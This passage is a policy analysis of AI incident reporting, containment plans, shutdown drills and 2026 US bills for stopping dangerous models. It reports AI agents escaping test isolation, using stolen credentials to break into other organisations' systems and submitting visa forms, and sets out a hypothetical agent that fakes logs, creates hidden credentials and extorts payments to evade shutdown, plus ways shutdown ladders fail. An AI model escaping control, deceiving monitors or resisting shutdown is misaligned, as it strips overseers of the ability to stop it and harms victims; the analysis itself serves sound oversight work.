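The last recommendation has the best evidence. Anthropic's models had been entering other organisations' systems since January, and the company found out within three days of reading about OpenAI's case. A confidential report to a state office would not have prompted that discovery unless the office passed the news on, and SB 53 provides no route for warning other developers. Kara notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely either. In July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. The other developers may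 have had no failures, or may not have looked for them.

A separate problem is that a developer's first account of its own incident tends to be incomplete, which independent investigation would address. OpenAI and Anthropic both invited METR to investigate, and OpenAI also invited Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. But a company that agrees to an investigation can also limit it, and Kara writes that the limited scope of the voluntary investigations so far left important questions unanswered.

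### The case against wider definitions

The usual objection is that a law requiring a report whenever a test unexpectedly reached the internet could overwhelm a small state office with mostly unimportant reports. When Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, a first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a closer review of those confirmed only the four known break-ins.

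That argument bears on where to set the threshold, but it gives little reason to require an injury. If the law covered any case in which an agent gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, Anthropic would have had four reports to make over eight months. OpenAI would have had perhaps a few more, since its agents also got into accounts on other services during other tests. An office could read all of those reports. The definition would still miss the warning signs inside OpenAI in June and early July, so it would need a second part covering agents that take control of the developer's own systems or escape from isolation. That part would bring in more reports of minor incidents, because escapes that lead to nothing further are probably more common than break-ins.

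Wider definitions might also discourage testing, because a developer that has to report every embarrassing result could run fewer hard tests or make them less realistic. Anthropic has already moved in this direction without any law requiring it. After the October disclosures, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This makes the tests safer but perhaps less informative about how a model behaves online, a trade-off Anthropic had raised in July.

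A reporting duty could do more harm by discouraging companies from searching old records. Anthropic chose to go through its transcripts, and each case it found brought bad publicity. If each had also triggered a legal deadline, a more cautious company might have decided not to look. Limiting the duty to effects outside the test would exempt ordinary experiments, but it would still cover the break-ins that such a search turns up, so the reason not to look would remain. A separate duty to monitor tests and keep the records would help more.

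Companies' strongest objection to reporting is probably legal exposure. A report on the Hugging Face case would describe in writing how one company's software used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have been a crime under the main US anti-hacking law. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, which matters a great deal in criminal law, but a civil claim for carelessness would not require intent.

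Prompt disclosure doesn't guarantee a lenient response either. When Anthropic told the White House about the visa forms and similar cases, the administration's new AI unit issued a statement calling them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The unit also said that notifying victims and repairing the harm was "not optional", though PJ Media noted that it did not specify a penalty for staying silent. A company's lawyers could conclude that a full report will definitely hurt the company, whereas the consequences of staying silent are uncertain.

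Safe harbours are meant to encourage companies to report early and candidly, either by sparing them some penalties or by having the authority agree not to use the report against them. California's exemption from public-records requests keeps a report from journalists and competitors but does not protect the company from enforcement. The European Commission goes a little further by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

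Legal protection would help most with the first notice, which a company has to write before it understands what happened. Anthropic's July statement attributed the break-ins mainly to a misconfigured test, and the company later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. Without some protection, a company that expected a lawsuit would have left out the explanation, and the authority would have received only the date and a one-sentence description.

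A badly drafted safe harbour could reward carelessness. If OpenAI had ignored its agents from May to July and then gained immunity by filing a report on 20 July, Hugging Face would have had good reason to object. A better one would protect the contents of the report, and perhaps waive the penalty for finding the problem late, but preserve the victim's right to compensation. A company that had concealed the incident should get none of these protections. Even with these limits, it is hard to predict whether companies would report more, so Kara's suggestion of a pilot seems right.

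## How ready developers and governments are to stop a model

None of the three state laws requires a developer to show that it can stop a model. Three publications from August to October 2026 give some idea of how ready developers and governments are: a rating of five companies' plans, a set of federal practices for incidents during testing, and a university study of whether US authorities could cut off a data centre's electricity.

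### What five developers have published

Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI development, rated Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI using public documents. It assessed how well each company logs and monitors its systems, whether the company halts them after a series of violations, and whether it uses independent auditors, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The most important criterion was whether the company had a concrete plan for containing a model that has escaped control.

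Guidelight uses "containment plan" to mean a protocol written in advance that takes effect when a company catches a model trying to get around human control. The plan specifies which access rights the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and under what conditions, and when the company must shut the model down completely.

Most of the companies had not published such a plan. OpenAI scored highest on this criterion, with 3 out of 5, and Meta and Anthropic scored lowest. OpenAI had no formal plan either, but Guidelight gave it credit for repeatedly pausing work, including training and internal use of models, after safety incidents. Guidelight criticised Anthropic because its August risk report did not mention restricting a model's deployment as a possible response to misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's aims.

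| Company | Reply to the rating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It has a procedure for restricting access rights, pausing workloads and shutting a model down completely, and has already used it |
| Anthropic | If it found a model trying to evade control, it would assess the risk to decide whether containment was appropriate |
| Google | The rating does not reflect all its safety measures; it did not answer whether it has an unpublished plan |
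| Meta | It declined to say whether it has an internal plan, and pointed to its existing system for assessing AI risks |

OpenAI's reply is the most informative because the company says it has used its procedure, which is better evidence than a procedure that exists only on paper. But it did not say which model it had stopped, who decided, or how long it took. In July, its agents reached the internet again a day after it restarted their tests, which suggests that the company can stop its systems but is not yet careful enough about restarting them.

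Anthropic's reply does not answer the question that a containment plan is supposed to settle beforehand. But the company withdrew two models within hours of the government's written order in June and promptly halted its hacking tests in July. Its low score probably reflects what it publishes more than its ability to stop a model.

A company may also have legal reasons to publish little. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer who founded Metaverse Law, told the magazine that a company could face a claim for misleading advertising if it makes a very specific public commitment and fails to keep it. SB 53 adds to this legal risk by penalizing developers that break their published frameworks.

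Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was surprised by how little the companies disclose about what they would do in a serious loss-of-control incident. The rating can't distinguish a company with a good private plan from one with no plan. But SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* points out that the rating concerns something outsiders could check, unlike forecasts of when AI might cause human extinction.

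### The federal practices for testing

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Three US agencies issued it on 16 October: NIST, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

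The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, since the definition doesn't require injury. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies ask companies to report both voluntarily, so the practices cover much of what the state laws leave out.

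The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page that an agent reads. This exclusion makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but a hijacked agent needs to be stopped just as quickly, so a company should use the same switch for both cases.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run, test or deployment starts or resumes. They also want a shutdown policy that covers unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or that someone has tampered with. The agencies seem to let each company decide who may order a stop, although they want software to shut down the affected agent run automatically and pause similar agents.

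National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills, severity scores for incidents, and outside auditors among its preparation measures. Companies should also have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, and assume that agents will often find and exploit any mistake in the setup.

Logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant, and complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did and the reasoning it recorded. Agents should have no access to the logs, the monitoring software, or the shutdown mechanism, which AI models have interfered with in tests. If investigators use an AI model to check the facts, it should come from a different model family from the agent's, and people should verify the key points.

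A company should also keep whatever model weights, intermediate versions and test environments an investigation needs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. An exact copy of a model is therefore less useful as evidence without good logs of the original run.

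The recovery practices are the most demanding. Before restarting agents, a company should:

- rebuild the system from versions it has verified, and fix or report the weaknesses the agent used
- check that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work
- show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did
- record the decision to restart and the risk it is accepting.

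If the incident happened during training, the recovery must also avoid teaching the model to repeat the behaviour or to hide it better. If OpenAI had replayed the 5 July takeover of an internal service before restarting the tests, it might have learned that its agents could still get out. These practices also partly fill the gap Perez found in the rules for restarting a stopped system.

The practices are not binding, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If courts used them that way, a developer that had never held a drill would have to justify that after an accident.

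In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote their guidance mainly for AI laboratories, although none of the organisations that agents had broken into was training or testing an agent. The article also criticises the monitoring practices for leaving out the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act on other systems. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in wider guidance. The second criticism still matters for shutdown, because a stopped agent may leave behind working credentials, and the victim's own logs may be the only records that the agent could not have written.

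### From monitoring to the power grid

People often suggest cutting off a model's electricity if its developer can't or won't stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this both quickly and lawfully.

The Brown report takes its definition of loss of control from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND. The definition covers only autonomous, general-purpose AI. The Brown report's six-step escalation ladder puts cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly step.

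| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem through monitoring | The developer, or the company running the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts or access tokens that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
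| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the company renting out the space | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

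The upper rungs can fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI has taken over the developer's systems, or because people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. These failures could easily happen together. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system might cause all of them itself, by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order the shutdown or by feeding them false monitoring data.

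Backup power is the clearest weakness of rung six, having the utility cut the electricity supply. Operators install it to keep data centres running when the grid connection fails, and it did so in two recent events. Officials would then have to wait for the fuel to run out or send someone in to switch off the generators. Anyone who could get in to do that could probably switch off the computers instead, so rung six often depends on the same access as rung four.

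Officials also need to know which building to disconnect. A model can run at many more sites than could have trained it, and those sites are smaller and harder to find. If the model moves to another country, an American utility cannot cut its power.

Officials' legal powers are uncertain even when they know where the hardware is. According to the Brown report, the realistic option is to ask a court to order a private company to act, and cutting grid power is a weak backstop. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. A moderately dangerous system on known hardware is a harder case, because the threat is serious enough to justify a shutdown but perhaps not to make anyone ignore the law.

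The study also excludes agents that can copy themselves to new machines faster than officials can find them and issue an order. Shutting down machines would probably not stop such agents at all, so the study's conclusions describe the more favourable case.

### A licensed model that the developer cannot reach

The Brown report gives a hypothetical example of the problem. A developer licenses a frontier model for private installation without releasing the weights to the public. A mid-sized firm fine-tunes the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses equipment for many companies.

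Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting payments, which it calls consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it.

Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false, normal-looking logs. Revoking its credentials fails because it has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut the agent down because the developer's licence controls only what the firm may build and sell, and the developer has no access to the fine-tuned agent or the machines running it. Anthropic described a similar lack of access to its models at the Pentagon.

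The firm is the obvious party to stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues separate loss of control from misuse and ordinary failure partly because, in the latter two cases, the authorities can order an owner to act, but the agent in their example also has an owner. An honest firm would probably switch off its machines within hours of believing a warning, but the false logs and the incoming money both give it reason not to believe one.

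If the firm refused, the data centre's operator would have to cut off a paying customer based on an outsider's claim, and might be sued if the claim was wrong. It would probably want a court order first. Network companies would then have to block every connection to the rented machines. Cutting the power would also affect the other companies in the building, which might include a hospital or a bank, and backup generators might keep the agent running anyway.

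SB 1047 would not have helped much in this case, because the developer did not control the copy and the firm could easily have used too little computing power to trigger the duty on data centres. A mid-sized firm would probably also earn too little from the system for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover it.

The false logs go beyond anything on METR's list of agent incidents, but much of the rest of the example has closer precedents. AI agents used stolen credentials to enter other organisations' systems in 2026, and a company that licenses weights for private use commonly gives up day-to-day control of the model. The example is therefore a reasonable test of a shutdown plan, though not a forecast.

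### What a credible capability needs

A shutdown mechanism works only if someone is allowed to use it, so the company should name a person who can order a halt at any hour, and a deputy. The company should require senior approval to start or resume a risky system, as the federal agencies recommend, but not to stop one, because a needless pause in a test usually does much less harm than a break-in.

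A duty officer will be too slow to stop some failures. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups took part (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The plan should list the events that trigger an automatic stop and leave the rest to the duty officer.

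That person also needs the right information. In June, OpenAI's security staff advised that a hacking test could continue. A clear chain of command would not have changed that advice unless the staff had also learned through it what another team had seen in May.

Next, the company needs an inventory of every copy of the model, including those held by cloud partners, licensees and its own researchers. The inventory should record who can switch off each copy. The federal practices specifically mention channels for copying weights or running a model without monitoring, which could leave copies out of the inventory.

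The inventory has to cover the model's credentials as well as its copies. Workshop participants observed that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services. Saul (2026), who runs an AWS team that helps customers respond to security incidents, recommends listing in advance the access keys, service accounts and other identities that an AI system uses.

Contracts determine how quickly the other hosts will act. The workshop also found that contracts need stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. A cloud partner's contract should set a deadline for withdrawing a model and name a contact who can be reached at night. A private licence could require the customer to maintain its own shutdown switch, disclose where the model runs, and stop it when the developer gives notice of a serious danger. These terms would have given the developer in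 the Brown example a legal claim, though a claim is slower than a switch.

A drill tests whether shutdown arrangements work. In a hypothetical drill, a developer practises withdrawing an old model that it was about to retire anyway.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A test alert reaches the duty officer | 0 |
| 02:20 | The duty officer orders the halt | 20 minutes |
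| 02:35 | The developer's own service refuses all requests | 35 minutes |
| 03:15 | The first cloud partner confirms that the model is off | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 06:30 | The second cloud partner confirms, after nobody answered its night contact number | 4 hours 30 minutes |

The developer stopped its own service in 35 minutes, but the full halt took four and a half hours because it depended on the slowest host. A working phone number could have cut three hours from the total, which faster engineering would hardly have changed. The public timings of Anthropic's June halt are too incomplete for a similar analysis.

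Published drill times would also give outsiders better evidence than Guidelight had. A company can disclose how long a halt took without showing attackers how the switch works. Reporting a past result also doesn't promise the same result in future, which should ease some of the legal worry. An outside auditor should watch the drill, choose a few copies from the inventory and check that they have stopped.

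A shutdown drill can't measure how long it takes anyone to notice a problem. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model in May. A switch that works in minutes is of little use during such a delay, so monitoring needs to be tested separately.

Finally, essential users need a fallback, or the person in charge may hesitate to order a shutdown. Saul suggests working out in advance what a company can isolate without breaking its live services, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. A hospital might switch to an older model that its staff have already tested, or work without AI for a day. The fallback should not be a customised version of the same model, which could share the fault. If the danger lies in the developer's own systems, the developer may have to shut down its older models too, and the hospital would need a model from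 another supplier.

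## Proposals in Congress and the White House, June to December 2026

Federal officials used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 because no law had been written for stopping a dangerous AI model. Since then, members of Congress have proposed several bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model, and most of these bills would also require companies to report incidents. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. As of 4 December 2026, none of these proposals was law, and the White House had obtained only voluntary commitments from companies.

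### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that slips out of human control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

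The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year from systems whose computing power cost over $100 million. It would therefore not cover a start-up's first model until the year after the start-up had earned that much. An established company would get no such delay for new models, because the U.S. House of Representatives text extends the duty to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which seems to include even unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems that a company offers to others. The exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use would matter little to companies of this size.

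Every company would need four abilities, ranging from suspending an account to a full shutdown. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) writes the detailed rules, it must also consider requiring milder measures. A company might have to slow a model's responses, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move customers to an earlier version. For example, if an agent began probing other companies' networks, its developer could cut off its web access and leave the rest of the service running.

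DHS would have 90 days to issue these rules through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. That deadline looks optimistic, since CISA is more than a year late with its rule on reporting cyberattacks. The government's power to order a shutdown does not appear to depend on the rules, so DHS might be able to order one before any company was legally required to be able to carry it out.

### What would count as an incident

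DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Covered incident | Must harm have occurred? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down | No | An agent moves its work to another server when an engineer tries to stop it |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | An agent wipes an airline's booking records, and the cancelled flights cost $120 million |
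| A system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | A model edits the log that its monitoring software reads |
| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | An agent doing routine maintenance removes its own safety restrictions |

California's law would cover the airline case only if property damage exceeded $1 billion. The Kill Switch Act also covers many near misses, because three of its four categories require no harm.

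The loss-of-control category may be too broad. Read literally, it covers an agent that is asked to correct one file and also rewrites ten others, because the agent has pursued an unintended goal. The bill gives more serious examples, such as disobedience in a system connected to critical infrastructure, but it does not limit the category to them. Companies would have to report each incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and a cautious company could send DHS many reports of minor incidents like this one.

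However, the bill does not cover people stealing model weights. Its list of incidents includes access to weights only when the AI system itself gains it without permission. DHS might receive a report about the ten rewritten files but not about a foreign intelligence service copying the whole model.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in might not count

A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, so Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, concluded that the incident, which helped to inspire the law, would not necessarily have triggered it.

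DHS could reasonably reply that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out of their sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to a controlled environment, and OpenAI could say that its test was still running. A court might accept either argument.

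The sponsors could settle the matter by excluding only conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The bill probably would not have authorised the June order against Anthropic either. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's filters in testing, and the published evidence does not describe a covered incident. Lieu nevertheless cited the hacking skills of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence that US law had fallen behind.

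### How an order would work

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to keep the model's weights and operating records, tell affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would have to check compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report the order to Congress.

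The bill gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force meanwhile. If DHS ordered a shutdown at 17:00 on Friday 4 June 2027, the company would have until 17:00 on Sunday to make this request. If it waited until then, the Secretary would have until Friday 11 June to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company would have until 3 August to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order.

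The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. A company that fixed the fault on 6 June could still be waiting in July for an official to confirm the fix.

A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe that much after 25 days. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so paying the fine could be cheaper than switching off its main products. DHS would probably not rely on the fine alone, because it can refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce compliance.

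### Bills that deal only with reporting

Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. Congress would have to be notified of the most serious incidents within a further 48 hours. Neither bill would automatically send reports to other developers.

If Congress passed both of Moran's bills unchanged, a company could have one report due to Commerce after seven days and another due to DHS after 15. The later report would go to the official with the power to order a shutdown. It would be simpler to require one report and have Commerce pass it to DHS the same day.

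The Secure AI Development Act, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on 21 July, would create a voluntary system with a channel for AI incident reports and a framework for testing models before release (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Companies that fear penalties might report more frankly through a voluntary channel, but it would do little to make unwilling companies report.

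### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts the state laws' four types of critical safety incident but makes two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, reportable whether or not anyone dies or is injured.

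This would close the largest gap in the state laws. The Hugging Face break-in would probably also be reportable. The bill does not define loss of control, but it would be hard to argue that OpenAI controlled agents running code on another company's machines. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, so the hacking test would not have exempted the break-in.

The duty to report would cover every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Further duties would apply to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This would include a well-funded laboratory that sells very little, which the Kill Switch Act's revenue test would miss.

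The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The thresholds match California's, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. So a company would have to report fairly minor events, but the government could stop a model only in an extreme case. That is sensible, because an unnecessary shutdown can leave customers without service, while an unnecessary report only takes a few hours.

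The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the risk passes. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill therefore deals with restarting a stopped model.

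Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence. If the auditor determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. California and Illinois allow a developer only 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk, and an auditor that has already reached its conclusion should not need longer.

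The bill would not expressly require a shutdown capability. Developers would have to publish their procedures for responding to critical safety incidents, but those procedures would not have to include a tested shutdown mechanism. The Commerce Department could therefore order a stop that the company had never practised.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. On 2 December, Targeted News Service carried the announcement that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

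In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the two with a revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan had outlined in November. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes incident reporting, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

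Internal testing and use matter a great deal here because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator inside the company might have heard in May or June that agents were getting around their restrictions. But the bill would have to make clear whether a hacking test counts as internal use. Otherwise, the evaluators might arrive only after the most dangerous experiments.

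The draft's main weakness is timing. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would not begin for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would have to use those powers without the test results that the rest of the act is meant to produce.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Requiring approval reduces the need for an emergency stop, because a model that fails its review never reaches customers. But the approval rule alone would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype, which was unreleased. The power to block models would also still be necessary, because a fault could appear six months after approval.

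The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verifiers rather than government testers. This approach would be quicker to set up if enough qualified firms exist, but the government would depend on private auditors for its evidence. The FRONTIER Act calls for yearly reports to Congress on whether those auditors are independent of the industry.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The company confirmed the draft was its own and called the contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

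Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically review each large developer and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The thresholds of harm are again the same as California's, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

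Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend a model at all, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage or deaths on that scale. This suggests that Commerce would have few precedents to put before a judge. It doesn't show that the threshold is too high, because the power is meant to be used before such harm occurs.

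Under the draft, an evaluator who became alarmed on the second day of a six-week review could finish the review before the 72-hour clock started. New York's law avoids this delay by starting its clock at either a reasonable belief or a formal determination. The draft would be considerably better if it required evaluators to report as soon as they had good reason to suspect an imminent risk.

Evaluators could also take payment from the companies they review, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Financial auditing works this way and has the same weakness, because an evaluator may want the company to hire it again.

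Separately, developers would have to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power to switch off models because it lost two of its own for 19 days. It had also called in June for a fair and transparent process, and a court hearing is a common way to provide one.

### What the White House has asked for

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

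In October, after Anthropic told officials about the visa applications its model had submitted, the White House demanded immediate disclosure of such incidents. It set no penalty for failing to disclose, and a statement alone cannot create a legal duty. California's law was then the only US frontier AI law in force that required incident reports, and the visa applications were far below its reporting threshold.

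The demand probably has some practical force anyway. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a model offline worldwide with one letter, so a company planning a release has good reason to keep officials informed. But "immediate" is too vague to be a useful deadline, because the statement does not specify whether the time runs from the first alarm or from the end of an investigation. A smaller developer that has never dealt with the White House also might not know that the demand applied to it.

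More recently, the administration's AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline implements the accord, but missing it would not by itself break a law. In July the White House had announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws that AI discovers. It could pass warnings between companies quickly, but it covers software flaws, not the behaviour of the models that find them.

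### Who may stop a model, and on what evidence

| Proposal | Who may stop a model | On what evidence | With what review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit; the order has no expiry date |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for 45 days | An expedited hearing, then the federal courts in Washington |
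| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | A serious and immediate danger, or a model that seems unacceptably dangerous before release | The sponsors promise "due process" |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | The judge decides before the model stops |

The MONITOR Act is harder to compare because its main safeguard is the approval a company needs before releasing a model.

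DHS could not have imposed the June suspension under the Kill Switch Act, because nothing officials have published amounts to a covered incident. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a known way around some filters created an imminent risk of catastrophe, and it would probably have failed on the published evidence.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have tried issuing a provisional order. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order could have lasted 45 days, more than twice as long as the actual suspension. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, but Fable 5 might have gone offline and returned before the government made any final finding.

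According to the summary, these emergency orders are the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have blocked the June letter, because the Commerce Secretary's stated ground was military intelligence use abroad, and he could have argued that export controls were still available. A bill meant to replace the improvised use of export law needs to state explicitly that it does so.

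### An agency order or a court order

The main reason to let an agency issue the order is that it can act faster than a court. An AI agent that is breaking into hospital computer systems at midnight may be in several more by morning. An agency can also employ specialists, use classified information, and adjust its order as the facts change. For example, it might first restrict one capability, then stop the model if that fails.

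The case for involving a judge is that officials may be wrong or have other motives. The June letter did not explain how the models created the risk it described, and other departments had not reviewed the decision. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time. There is no proof that the dispute influenced the order, but a company in that position has reason to want someone outside the administration to examine the evidence. Customers have the same interest, since they lose the service whether or not the order was justified.

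Proof is a more serious problem for court orders than speed. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours and, in an emergency, without first hearing the other side. But on the first night of an incident, the government may have only a few logs and an engineer's concerns, while the developer has most of the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to show a judge that more than 50 people or more than $1 billion were at imminent risk, and a judge who was unsure would presumably leave the model running.

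The agency proposals also differ in how much a court could later do about an order. The Kill Switch Act sends a company straight to an appeals court, which normally reviews a written record and does not hear witnesses. The FRONTIER Act begins with an administrative hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. The hearing gives a company a much better chance of exposing a technical mistake.

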